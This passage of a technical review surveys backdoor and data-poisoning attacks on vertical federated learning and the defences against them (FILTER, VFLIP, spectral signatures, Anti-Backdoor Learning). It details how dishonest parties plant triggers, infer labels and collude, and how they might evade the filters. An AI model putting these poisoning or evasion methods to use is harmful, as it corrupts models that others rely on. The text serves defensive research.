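Bai and colleagues also tested existing defences designed for ordinary models or horizontal systems. Pruning reduced the attack's success only when it was heavy enough to damage the model, which agrees with Cho and colleagues' later results. Adding random noise to the embeddings lowered clean accuracy faster than it lowered attack success.

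Smoothing also reduced clean accuracy more than attack success. The active party replaced each number in the embedding with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours to blur the trigger. At the strongest setting, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell only from 98.43% to 95.93%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.08% to 68.22%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell from 96.24% to 37.89%, and the attack still worked 91.92% of the time. Clean accuracy evidently depended more on the fine detail in the embeddings than the attack did.

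A method that searches for the smallest change needed to move clean samples into a given class never flagged VILLAIN's target class. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for training samples with suspiciously low loss, also found few poisoned samples. Bai and colleagues attribute this to VILLAIN making poisoned samples easier to learn, which is puzzling because easily learned samples should have low loss. Timing may be a better explanation, since VILLAIN starts poisoning only after label inference.

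The active party can also try to block label inference by adding noise to the gradients. Bai and colleagues measured the noise with ε, the differential privacy parameter, where a smaller value means more noise. Label inference still worked when ε was above 1. Below 1, both label inference and the model became less accurate. They suggest that a better defence might compare a party's embeddings with its own past ones.

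### Triggers in the raw data

The attacker has difficulty planting the backdoor when the model already recognises low-risk customers from honest features, because the factor (1 − p) in the weight update is then small. If p is 0.98, a poisoned sample moves the weights by only a fiftieth of the maximum. An attacker that could relabel high-risk customers as low risk would avoid this problem, since p would start out low. An attacker that can't control the labels can instead make the honest features less useful.

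Xuan's BadVFL does this with the raw data. The attacker looks for target-class samples by comparing gradient directions. It then replaces each one's data with that of another random sample from the same batch and adds the trigger. In the insurance example, records labelled "low risk" would contain the step counts of people from every risk class. Those step counts would no longer help to predict the label, so the trigger would be the only consistent clue in the wearable maker's contribution.

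The replacement accounts for about half of the attack's success on the harder image datasets. With 1% of the training data poisoned, Xuan and colleagues reached attack success rates of 94.98% on CIFAR-10 and 93.15% on ImageNet. Adding the trigger without replacing the data gave 46.16% and 44.13%. On breast-tissue images and film reviews, the full attack reached about 99%. Clean accuracy barely changed except on the breast-tissue images, where it fell from 91.90% to 89.52%.

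Poisoning more than 3% of the data made the attack less effective. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the top model relying more on the other party's features. Most of their experiments used a linear top model. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adding hidden layers weakened the attack because label inference became less accurate.

Swapping the data makes the wearable maker's embedding under a record number describe a different person from the embeddings of honest parties such as the clinic. A defender that checks whether these embeddings normally occur together has a reasonable chance of noticing the swap.

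Naseri's BadVFL has the narrower goal of making triggered samples from one class, the source class, pass as the target class. Suppose the source class is "high risk" and the target class is "low risk". The wearable maker adds the trigger to copies of high-risk customers' data and computes their embeddings. It then alters the data of some low-risk customers, within a limit on the size of the change, until their embeddings are close to those of the triggered copies. The insurer still labels these customers "low risk", so the top model learns to give that label to embeddings in that region. The embedding of a triggered high-risk applicant later falls in the same region, so the model labels the applicant "low risk".

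This is how Naseri and colleagues describe the attack in their list of steps and in their conclusion. Their main equation describes the reverse, in which triggered source-class samples move towards clean target-class samples. Both procedures make the two classes overlap, which explains why the attack works and why it reduces accuracy.

For images, the attacker places the trigger where the surrogate classifier is most sensitive to changes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 62% with random positions to 85%. Clean accuracy was 77%, down from 81% without an attack. The main result uses a poisoning budget of 10%, which Naseri's steps apply to the target class alone. On CIFAR-10, that would be 500 images, the same number as VILLAIN's 1% of the full training set.

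| Share of target class poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 72% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% |

A defender might detect the overlap as growing confusion between two particular classes, or as odd samples within the target class. Naseri and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing the most anomalous embeddings from each class during training. This reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 34% and clean accuracy from 77% to 75%. The defender had a large advantage in this test because it knew how many samples the attacker had poisoned.

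VILLAIN can also use triggers placed in the raw data. In Bai and colleagues' tests, small triggers of this kind worked more than 98% of the time on five of the six datasets. They doubted that their method would work on graph neural networks, which learn from links between records as well as from the records themselves. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* has since described an attack on these networks called BVG, which needs only four known members of the target class.

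### Several attackers working together

Two dishonest parties can divide one trigger between them. Naseri and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with ten parties, splitting a 5 × 5 pixel trigger into two strips. The attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.1% for one attacker using the whole trigger. Clean accuracy was 80.3% with two attackers and 77.5% with one, so cooperation mainly reduced the damage to the model.

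Lee and colleagues tested a much larger group of colluding attackers, five of the ten parties. The attackers vote on which samples to poison. Each one then replaces its data for those samples with artificial data from its variational autoencoder and adds its part of a bright pattern. The artificial data broadly resemble the target class but are harder to recognise, so the top model relies more on the pattern.

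On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 97.65% of the time with the artificial data and 12.13% without it. In a version where each attacker had its own small trigger, the success rate fell from 98.79% when the attackers chose samples by vote to 34.45% when they chose independently, because many samples then contained only part of the overall trigger and the top model had no consistent pattern to learn.

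Lee and colleagues compared their attack with Xuan's BadVFL and VILLAIN, which they had adapted for several attackers. They also added noise to the gradients that the active party returns.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without noise | Success with noise | Clean accuracy without noise | Clean accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 93.95% | 89.50% | 58.24% | 47.84% |
| Xuan's BadVFL | 36.45% | 9.38% | 58.62% | 37.12% |
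| VILLAIN | 67.10% | 2.26% | 58.06% | 33.25% |

The noise almost eliminated VILLAIN but also lowered clean accuracy by about 25 percentage points, so it wouldn't be a usable defence here. It was far more practical on MNIST, where VILLAIN's success rate fell from 53.29% to 0.66% and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Lee's own attack still worked on both datasets because it infers labels without gradients.

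Lee and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far a system trained under attack may remain from a point where the gradient is zero. The limit includes a term, 2Kδ, that doesn't shrink with further training. K is the number of participants, including the active party, and δ measures how much the attackers disturb the gradients. They expect δ to grow when the attackers share more features. The limit doesn't measure the actual damage, though, and in one CIFAR-10 comparison clean accuracy was 58.59% with the attack and 58.99% without it.

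Collusion is a particular problem for defences that compare parties. If the wearable maker is the only attacker, the insurer can compare that company's embedding with those of several honest companies. If half of the parties send embeddings that support the same false class, the insurer will find it much harder to tell which half is wrong.

### Acting only at prediction time

The attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues uses no poisoning. The attacker trains honestly, then clusters the embeddings it has recorded and uses a few labelled samples to identify the target class's cluster.

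The attacker then takes the centre of that cluster, multiplies it by an amplification factor and adds a little random variation. It sends the result in place of the applicant's embedding. The amplification helps the attacker outweigh the honest parties, which are still sending evidence for the applicant's true class. In a linear top model, doubling the embedding doubles its contribution to the score. The top model has already learned from honest training to recognise target-class embeddings, so the attacker doesn't need to plant a hidden rule in it.

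With four passive parties and one labelled sample per class, the attack succeeded 85.08% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93.97% on MNIST. On CINIC-10, it succeeded 54.25% of the time even with 32 passive parties. Defences that look for poisoned samples or prune the top model had little effect, as one would expect when the attacker has planted nothing. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 84.13% of the time with Anti-Backdoor Learning and 84.45% with adversarial neuron pruning.

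Liu, Lou and their co-authors also ran VILLAIN with four passive parties, and it succeeded only 7.85% of the time on CIFAR-10, whereas Bai and colleagues had reported 98.57% with four parties. Label inference probably explains much of the gap. About 91% of the samples that VILLAIN selected in Bai's experiment belonged to the target class, but label inference in the newer comparison was only about 21% accurate. That accuracy was almost the same for all four attacks, which suggests that they shared one inference method and that VILLAIN ran without its own. On Criteo, an advertising dataset with two classes, all four attacks succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Such large differences between set-ups are a good reason for the common benchmark that Zhao and colleagues later built.

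The triggerless attack still leaves evidence at prediction time, because amplification makes the embedding longer. Liu, Lou and their co-authors tested a defence in which the active party records the length of each party's longest embedding during training and replaces any later embedding that is longer. This cut the attack's success rate to 0.08% on MNIST, but only to 36.47% on CIFAR-10 and 62.78% on CINIC-10. Honest embeddings vary more in length on the harder datasets, so an amplified one is less likely to exceed the limit.

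### Clean-label and dirty-label

Researchers use these two terms inconsistently. Bai and colleagues use "clean-label" for an attacker that poisons only samples already in the target class because it can't relabel any others. Lee and colleagues agree that every backdoor attack by a passive party must be clean-label, and Naseri and colleagues use the term for their own attack.

The replacement attack doesn't fit this division well. It never changes the insurer's stored labels, so it is literally clean-label. But it puts the trigger on samples of any class and trains the bottom model as if they belonged to the target class, so it works much more like a dirty-label attack. Liu, Lou and their co-authors use the terms differently. Their "dirty-label" version changes the prediction for any sample, and their "clean-label" version changes it only for samples that seem to come from one chosen source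 class.

VILLAIN and Xuan's BadVFL mostly poison records whose stored label is the target class, so the insurer defending against them can concentrate its search on those records. The replacement attack can poison records with any label, and the triggerless attack poisons none.

| Attack | Place of the trigger | Knowledge needed | Trace visible to the active party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement attack of Liu, Zou and colleagues | Raw data | At least one target-class sample | Another record's embedding or a random vector, unless encryption hides it |
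| BASL | Whole embedding | A few labelled samples | Nearly identical embeddings under many record numbers |
| VILLAIN | Added to the embedding | One target-class sample | Unusual combinations of individually normal values |
| Naseri's BadVFL | Raw data | Labelled samples of the source and target classes | Overlap between two classes and lower clean accuracy |
| Xuan's BadVFL | Raw data | One target-class sample | Embeddings that don't match the other parties' data for the same person |
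| Collusive attack of Lee and colleagues | Raw data of several parties | Labels for typically under 1% of samples, and shared features | A strong pattern spread across several parties' embeddings |
| Triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues | None | At least one labelled sample per class | None in training; unusually long or conflicting embeddings at prediction time |

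## Filtering poisoned samples during training

An insurer that can't repair the wearable maker's network can still choose which samples its own top model learns from. If it could identify the samples that carry a trigger, it could drop or relabel them, and the top model would never learn the shortcut. Because the insurer doesn't know what the trigger looks like, it has to assume that the poisoned samples within a class form a group that differs measurably from the clean ones.

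### Two methods from centrally trained models

Filtering comes from work on models that one company trains by itself on data from outside sources. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record the output of its last hidden layer for every sample. They compress these outputs and split each class into two clusters. A clean class tends to split into two groups of similar size (70/30 at worst), while a poisoned class splits into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method correctly identified 99.97% of MNIST samples as clean or poisoned.

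Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each sample in a class an outlier score instead:

score_i = ((R_i − R̄) · v)²

One filtering method scores each training sample by how far the network's internal representation of it lies from the class average, measured along the direction in which the class varies most. If poisoned samples lie far from the rest of the class, this direction tends to point towards them, so they get high scores. Defenders who expect a share ε of the class to be poisoned remove the highest-scoring 1.5ε of its samples and retrain the network. On CIFAR-10, this brought the misclassification of triggered images to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code.

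Tran and colleagues also proved that the two groups are separable if their averages are far enough apart:

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The averages have to be at least √60σ, or about 7.7σ, apart if 10% of a class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart if 1% is. The method can work at shorter distances, but without this guarantee.

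Both methods were designed to find mislabelled samples, such as a stop sign with a sticker that the attacker has labelled as a speed limit. Chen, Carvalho and their co-authors think their method works because such a sample still resembles a stop sign inside the network. But a passive party can't change labels, and most of the samples that VILLAIN poisons do belong to the target class.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images that resemble the target class. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of them, even though the defence was given the class to search and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. In the best case it found about half. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering also separates poisoned from clean samples poorly when the trigger is as subtle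 as a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image.

### Removing the outliers from each class

Naseri and colleagues tried a simple version of this approach against BadVFL, their own attack on vertical federated learning. The active party runs an Isolation Forest on the embeddings that one party has sent for one class. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a sample as anomalous if a few splits are enough to separate it from the others. The active party then leaves the most anomalous samples out of the top model's training.

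The fall in the attack's success rate from 85% to 34%, reported in the previous section, depended on the defender knowing how many samples were poisoned. A real insurer would have to guess that number. It also wouldn't know the target class, so it would have to remove the same share of every class. At 10%, that means discarding 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. If the insurer guessed too low, the attack could still succeed, since poisoning 1% of the target class was enough for a 61% success rate.

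Naseri and colleagues add that the computing cost rises quickly with the amount of training data. Random noise is much cheaper, and in the same setting it did nearly as well: Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, added to the embeddings, cut the success rate to 42% with almost no loss of accuracy. (Bai and colleagues had much less luck with noise against VILLAIN.)

Outlier removal is a suitable defence against Naseri's BadVFL because that attack pushes some target-class samples towards another class. VILLAIN instead adds a small pattern to the honest embedding. When Hu and colleagues plotted a batch of CIFAR-10 embeddings from a VILLAIN attack, the poisoned embeddings lay close to clean ones of the same class.

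The size of the trigger helps explain this. In Hu's experiments, VILLAIN changes five positions in the embedding, each by β times a typical standard deviation, so it moves the embedding by at most √5 × β, or about 2.2β, standard deviations. If 10% of the target class is poisoned, as in VILLAIN's default setting on CIFAR-10, the spectral guarantee applies to the raw embeddings only when β is about 3.5 or more.

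Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that effective attacks are easy to tell apart from clean data. They scored embeddings by how far they depart from the benign distribution, then calculated the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random poisoned embedding scores higher than a random clean one. It was close to 1.0 for attacks that worked well, and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. A two-dimensional plot like Hu's can hide differences in the full embedding, so poisoned embeddings may be more distinct than they appear there. But an insurer doesn't have a separate set of benign embeddings to compare against during training.

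### Samples that the model learns too quickly

Another approach is to look at how the model responds to a sample. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss. The average loss always fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, because a trigger is a much simpler clue to the label than the shape of the object in the image. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs.

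Discarding the samples with the lowest loss doesn't work, however, because some poisoned samples keep a high loss and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned samples to succeed. After about 20 epochs, many clean samples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples early in training. Whenever a sample's loss drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up, but the loss of poisoned samples falls so fast that it tends to stay below 0.5 anyway. The defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In the next step, called unlearning, the defender trains the model to do worse on these samples, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

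Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that poisoned samples are present from the start of training, but a passive party can start poisoning later. In Hu's tests, the method only reduced VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 67.1%.

### How FILTER works

FILTER, which Hu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, lets the attacker plant the backdoor, then uses the backdoored model to find the poisoned samples. It assumes the attacker already knows enough labels, and it doesn't need clean reference data. In the experiments, the defence starts at epoch 85 of 100.

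The first filter targets attacks such as BASL, which send nearly the same vector for many records. Within each batch, the active party measures the distance between embeddings that come from the same party and have the same label:

d_ij = ‖e_i − e_j‖

The defence groups embeddings that are less than τ apart, with τ = 0.001 by default. It then gives random labels to the samples in each party's largest group, so that the repeated embedding no longer predicts any class.

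The second filter is for triggers that leave most of the embedding intact. At epoch 85, the active party creates a new top model with random weights. In each batch, it trains this model on the 15% of samples for which the old top model has the highest loss. The old model has learned the backdoor, so its loss on poisoned samples should be low and the new model should train on few of them. The other parties continue to use gradients from the old model.

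From the next epoch on, the active party scores every sample using both models:

score = L(old) / |L(old) − L(new)|

Suppose the old model gives a poisoned sample's label a probability of 0.98, a loss of 0.020. The fresh model, which hasn't learned the trigger, gives it 0.10, a loss of 2.303. The score is the old model's loss divided by the difference between the two losses, 0.020/2.282, or about 0.009. For a clean sample, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.85, with losses of 0.051 and 0.163 and a score of 0.051/0.111, or about 0.46. The fresh model trains on the samples with the highest scores.

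These are convenient examples, and two others are less so:

| Sample | Old model's probability for the label | Fresh model's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, and the fresh model can't classify it | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Clean but difficult, and the old model has memorised it | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| Poisoned, but its honest features reveal the class | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Clean and easy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

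The difficult clean sample looks more suspicious than the second poisoned one. Hu and colleagues accept filtering out some difficult clean samples, because the fresh model can't classify them anyway and loses little without them. Failing to filter out poisoned samples is more of a concern with VILLAIN, whose poisoned samples keep their honest features.

The share of each batch that the fresh model trains on grows every epoch, from 15% to 28%, then to 62% by epoch 90 and 90% by about epoch 98. In the last epochs, FILTER adds an unlearning step, in which the active party also trains the fresh model on the lowest-scoring 10% with shuffled labels. This should break the link between the trigger and the target class even if some poisoned samples got through earlier. After training, the active party discards the old top model and uses the fresh one for predictions.

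### Results on five datasets

Hu and colleagues tested FILTER on two tables of bank customers and three image collections, with two parties that each hold half the features. They tested it against VILLAIN, BASL (which they call "Optimal Trigger"), Naseri's BadVFL and a simple "Mask" attack that overwrites part of the embedding with a fixed pattern. The attacker poisoned 3% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate without and with FILTER.

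| Attack | Bank Marketing | German Credit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 99.5% → 0.0% | 69.0% → 9.0% | 100.0% → 10.4% | 91.0% → 10.5% | 93.6% → 3.9% |
| BASL | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 0.0% | 94.0% → 0.2% | 93.7% → 0.1% |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 77.8% → 0.0% | 42.0% → 11.0% | 45.9% → 27.3% | 73.1% → 23.3% | 93.6% → 32.3% |
| Mask | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 2.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 88.7% → 17.4% | 92.9% → 9.4% |

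Clean accuracy never fell by more than about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with VILLAIN, for example, it fell from 72.3% to 70.7%. With four or eight parties, FILTER usually kept the attack success rate below 20%, but clean accuracy fell by more than five points in one BadVFL test on CINIC-10 with four parties.

The perfect results on Bank Marketing may be weak evidence that filtering works. FILTER's clean accuracy there is 88.1% or 88.2% against every attack, and several other defences also score 88.1%. Close to nine in ten customers in this dataset turned down the bank's offer, so a model that always predicted a refusal would be about as accurate and would also be immune to a trigger for the opposite answer. On CINIC-10, the undefended results for BadVFL and VILLAIN are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

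Hu and colleagues combine the two measures in a defence effectiveness score, which is 50% for a defence that changes nothing and 100% for one that eliminates the attack without reducing accuracy. FILTER averaged between 84.1% and 98.6%, depending on the attack, and none of the four defences they compared it with averaged more than 79.1%. They state that FILTER scored at least 80% in every case, but their own results include a score of 68.7% for BadVFL on MNIST. The score is also rather generous, since neuron pruning got 63.1% in a test where it cut clean accuracy from 58.1% to 15.2%.

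FILTER performs worst against BadVFL. Hu and colleagues point out that the second filter needs poisoned samples to have a low loss, which is less likely when the attack is weak. The type of attack probably matters too. Li and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly for feature-collision attacks, which make samples of one class resemble another inside the network. Naseri's BadVFL works similarly, so some of its poisoned samples may have a high loss rather than a suspiciously low one.

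### Which parts do the work

Hu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of FILTER on CIFAR-10. These are the resulting attack success rates:

| Version | VILLAIN | BASL | Naseri's BadVFL | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.99% | 94.04% | 72.14% | 88.73% |
| Full FILTER | 10.52% | 0.18% | 28.46% | 17.41% |
| Without the first filter | 14.05% | 84.86% | 30.46% | 12.74% |
| Without unlearning | 55.13% | 0.00% | 32.64% | 28.65% |
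| With an older score | 31.44% | 0.00% | 83.31% | 31.14% |

The first filter matters only for BASL, where it accounts for nearly all of the defence's effect. Against VILLAIN, the second filter without unlearning still leaves an attack success rate of 55%, so many poisoned samples must be reaching the fresh model. This fits the third row of the scoring example. Scoring seems to put enough poisoned samples in the bottom tenth for unlearning to work, without fully separating them from the clean ones.

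The older score is the squared difference between the two losses. It does not account for whether the old model's loss was low, and it performed worse against BadVFL than no defence. Small differences in the table are weaker evidence because the paper reports both 28.46% and about 23.3% for BadVFL under what appear to be the same settings.

The threshold τ is hard to set. Hu and colleagues' tests only partly support their claim that a larger τ is safer but reduces accuracy. Raising τ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy, by four points with VILLAIN, but it also raised BadVFL's success rate from 23.25% to 52.18%. They chose 0.001 after comparing attack success rates, which an insurer that doesn't know the trigger can't measure.

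### Ways around the filters

An attacker can try to get past the first filter by adding noise to the vector it repeats. For an embedding of 64 numbers, independent noise with standard deviation s puts two copies about 11s apart, so with s above roughly 0.0001 the distance would usually exceed the default τ. Hu and colleagues expect this much variation to stop the trigger from working, and in their tests BASL failed with noise on every dataset except CIFAR-10. An attacker could also rotate between several distinct vectors, because the filter relabels only the largest group from each party.

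Honest data can also repeat. If several low-risk customers don't wear their fitness trackers for a month, the wearable maker has the same row of zeros for each of them, and its bottom model gives them identical embeddings. The first filter would mistake their records for poisoned samples and give them random labels. This error is most likely in tables with few distinct values. Accuracy on German Credit stayed between 76% and 79%, but that dataset has only 1,000 records, and the Bank Marketing results are inconclusive on this point.

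A more obvious tactic is to start the attack late, when the fresh model is already training. Neither model has learned the trigger by then, so both have a similar loss on the new poisoned samples. Those samples then get high scores and enter the fresh model's training set, but the attacker has little time left to exploit this. When Hu and colleagues had the attacker start at epoch 90, or stop at epoch 97 to avoid the unlearning step, FILTER still kept the success rate low, and the unusual timing weakened the attack itself.

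The paper doesn't test heavier poisoning. With 3% of the data poisoned, a batch of 256 contains about eight poisoned samples, and the lowest-scoring tenth can hold 26. In a ten-class task, an attacker that poisons only the target class can barely fill that tenth. In a two-class task such as loan default, the target class may be half the batch, so most of the poisoned samples could end up in the trusted 90%. The paper acknowledges that a batch can contain too much poison for the split and relies on unlearning to deal with the rest. Li and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that unlearning 1% of the data could undo an attack that had poisoned half the data. Heavy poisoning also tends to reduce accuracy, which might expose the attacker.

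A bigger limitation is that FILTER replaces only the top model. In the replacement attack of Liu, Zou and colleagues, the wearable maker trains its own bottom model to give triggered data embeddings that look like those of a genuine low-risk customer. A new top model would still learn to treat such embeddings as low risk. Hu and colleagues didn't test FILTER against this attack.

The evaluation of FILTER also didn't measure utility recovery, which is whether the model classifies triggered samples correctly once the defence is in place. BASL's trigger replaces the whole embedding, so even a top model that has learned to ignore the trigger has to classify the applicant with half of the information missing. An attack success rate of 0.2% therefore doesn't mean that the insurer gets the right answer. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark measures utility recovery for eight defences, but FILTER isn't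 one of them.

The triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues leaves no poisoned training samples for a filter to find, and Anti-Backdoor Learning barely affected it. FILTER's new top model would presumably be as easy to fool as the old one, since it must recognise genuine low-risk embeddings to be useful. To catch this attacker, the insurer would have to check the embeddings that arrive with each new application.

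## Checking each party's embedding at prediction time

Because the wearable maker's and the clinic's embeddings describe the same applicant, the insurer can check one against the other. Someone with a heart condition may walk less than average and also have worrying blood tests, so if both companies are honest, one's embedding gives some clue to the other's. A trigger can break this link because the wearable maker adds it regardless of the applicant's health, while the clinic's embedding still reflects the applicant's actual condition.

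A defence can look for this mismatch in every new application without knowing how or when the attacker planted the backdoor. It may also detect Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack, because an embedding that resembles a low-risk customer's still conflicts with a high-risk customer's blood tests.

### How VFLIP predicts one embedding from another

VFLIP, which Cho and colleagues presented at the ESORICS security conference in 2024, repairs embeddings with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, in this case embeddings. It is unrelated to the confusional autoencoder, a defence that disguises labels.

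Once the main model is trained, the active party trains the autoencoder on embeddings from the last epoch. Training alternates between reconstructing one party's embedding from all the others and reconstructing it from just one other party's embedding.

The pairwise task is essential for clean accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class photo collection, training the autoencoder on only the first task gave a clean accuracy of 25% to 41%, compared with 70% to 73% for training on both. Training on only the pairwise task kept accuracy just as high, but Xuan's BadVFL then succeeded 10.8% of the time when the attacker knew the labels, compared with 1.3% with both tasks.

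At prediction time, the active party measures how far party i's real embedding h_i is from the version that the autoencoder rebuilds from party j's embedding:

s(j→i) = ‖ĥ(j→i) − h_i‖

It compares this error with a threshold for party i:

t_i = μ_i + ρσ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of party i's errors on the training embeddings, and ρ sets how unusual an error has to be. Cho and colleagues use ρ = 2 for most datasets and 2.5 for Imagenette.

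The method exploits the attacker's lack of control over the labels. During training, the wearable maker puts its trigger only on records it believes to be low risk. The autoencoder therefore learns from examples that sometimes pair the trigger with a healthy-looking embedding from the clinic, but rarely with an unhealthy-looking one. At prediction time, the attacker uses the trigger on applicants whose clinic embeddings look unhealthy.

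In the earlier linear example, a high-risk applicant's honest embedding was (0.2, 0.2), and the trigger changed it to (0.7, −0.3). Suppose the autoencoder predicts (0.2, 0.2) from the clinic's embedding. The error is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If training errors averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.40, and the triggered embedding's error exceeds it. A trigger of half the strength gives (0.45, −0.05) and an error of 0.35, which is below the threshold, but it still raises the applicant's chance of being graded low risk from 27% to 50%.

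### The vote

A large error could come from either party's embedding, because if the wearable maker's embedding is a poor match for the clinic's, the clinic's is probably a poor match for the wearable maker's too. VFLIP therefore uses a vote, in which party j's embedding counts as one vote against party i whenever s(j→i) exceeds t_i. The active party computes all the votes, so an attacker can influence them only through the embedding it sends.

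Under the published rule, the active party flags an embedding that receives more than N/2 votes, where N is the number of parties that supply embeddings. Since no party votes on itself, an embedding can receive at most N − 1 votes.

| Parties | Votes available | Votes needed | What it takes to flag an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Impossible |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Every other embedding must count against it |
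| 8, with one attacker | 7 | 5 | Five of the seven honest embeddings |
| 8, with three attackers | 7 | 5 | All five honest embeddings, if the attackers' embeddings don't count against one another |

The condition in the last row is realistic for attackers that cooperate. They put their triggers on the same training records, so the autoencoder learns that the triggers appear together.

The rule suits Cho and colleagues' assumption that fewer than half of the parties are dishonest. Honest parties then always have enough votes to flag an attacker, and the dishonest ones are too few to flag an honest party by themselves. The protection disappears if exactly half are dishonest. In the collusive attack of Lee and colleagues, for example, five of the ten parties colluded, so the five honest ones could not have supplied the six votes needed.

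Detection is fragile when it needs every honest vote. Suppose each honest embedding has a 90% chance of producing a vote against an attacker, independently of the others. VFLIP would flag a lone attacker 73% of the time with four parties and 97% of the time with eight. With three cooperating attackers among eight parties, it would flag each one only 59% of the time. Real votes all concern the same suspicious embedding, so they aren't independent, and unanimity is more likely than these figures suggest.

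The two-party case matters because many vertical federations are that small. If the insurer has no features of its own, the wearable maker and the clinic are the only parties. If the insurer adds a bottom model, there are three parties, and the other two must both count against a suspect. Cho and colleagues tested only four and eight parties.

Other researchers have nevertheless reported that VFLIP detects attacks in two-party systems. Zhao and colleagues found strong detection on Vehicle, and *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some detection. Neither result is possible under the published rule, so both implementations probably count votes differently. If a single vote were enough to flag an embedding, VFLIP might often flag both at once, since each is a poor match for the other. The autoencoder would then have no embedding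 to work from, and every such applicant would get the same prediction.

### Rebuilding the embeddings

After the vote, the active party removes any flagged embedding and feeds the rest to the autoencoder, which rebuilds the whole set. For every sample, the top model makes its prediction from the rebuilt embeddings, including those of honest parties, even when the vote flags none.

Rebuilding gives VFLIP a second way to stop a trigger. Cho and colleagues varied the strength of VILLAIN's trigger from 0.1 to 4.5 and found that VFLIP still worked against triggers weaker than 2, which are harder to spot. They credit the rebuilding step with removing triggers that the vote misses. It probably does so because the training exercises never reward the autoencoder for copying an embedding in its input. Its version of the wearable maker's embedding should therefore depend heavily on what the other parties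 sent. In the numerical example, this would pull the half-strength trigger back towards (0.2, 0.2).

The same step also discards some legitimate information. When the active party removes an embedding, the autoencoder can replace it only with an estimate based on the other parties' embeddings. At best, the insurer's prediction for that applicant is then as good as it would be without the wearable maker's information.

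### What VFLIP achieved

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against VILLAIN and Xuan's BadVFL on three image datasets, NUS-WIDE (a dataset of image and text features), and Bank Marketing. They report that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. The averages in their detailed results differ slightly, falling from 79.3% to 7.3% with one attacker among four parties and from 99.7% to 8.4% with three among eight.

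They also tried four older defences, choosing the settings for pruning and embedding noise that lowered attack success most without spoiling accuracy. These are the averages over the 20 combinations of dataset, attack and label knowledge with one attacker:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial neural pruning | 76.0% | 77.2% |
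| Ordinary pruning | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| DP-SGD | 58.7% | 77.8% |
| VFLIP | 7.3% | 76.1% |

Ordinary pruning reduced accuracy almost as much as VFLIP did, but did very little to stop the attacks. DP-SGD, which limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to it during training, cut VILLAIN's average success rate from 78.9% to 26.4% when the attacker had to infer the labels. When the attacker knew the labels, VILLAIN still succeeded 78.3% of the time.

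The amount of poison explains this difference better than poor label inference does. The attacker that knew the labels had a poisoning budget of 50% and started after epoch 5, while the attacker that had to infer them had a budget of 10% and started after epoch 20. In separate tests, DP-SGD became much less effective against VILLAIN as the budget grew, while VFLIP's performance stayed stable from 10% to 90%. DP-SGD only slightly reduced the accuracy of label inference on CIFAR-10, from 89.3% to 88.2%.

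Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary classification errors. If a ten-class model with 75% accuracy spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.8% of samples from other classes end up in the target class without any trigger. With VFLIP, VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.8% when the attacker knew the labels and 3.2% when it didn't, so there was almost nothing left to remove. Xuan's BadVFL, by contrast, still succeeded 13.95% of the time on CIFAR-10 without label knowledge, down from 30.58%.

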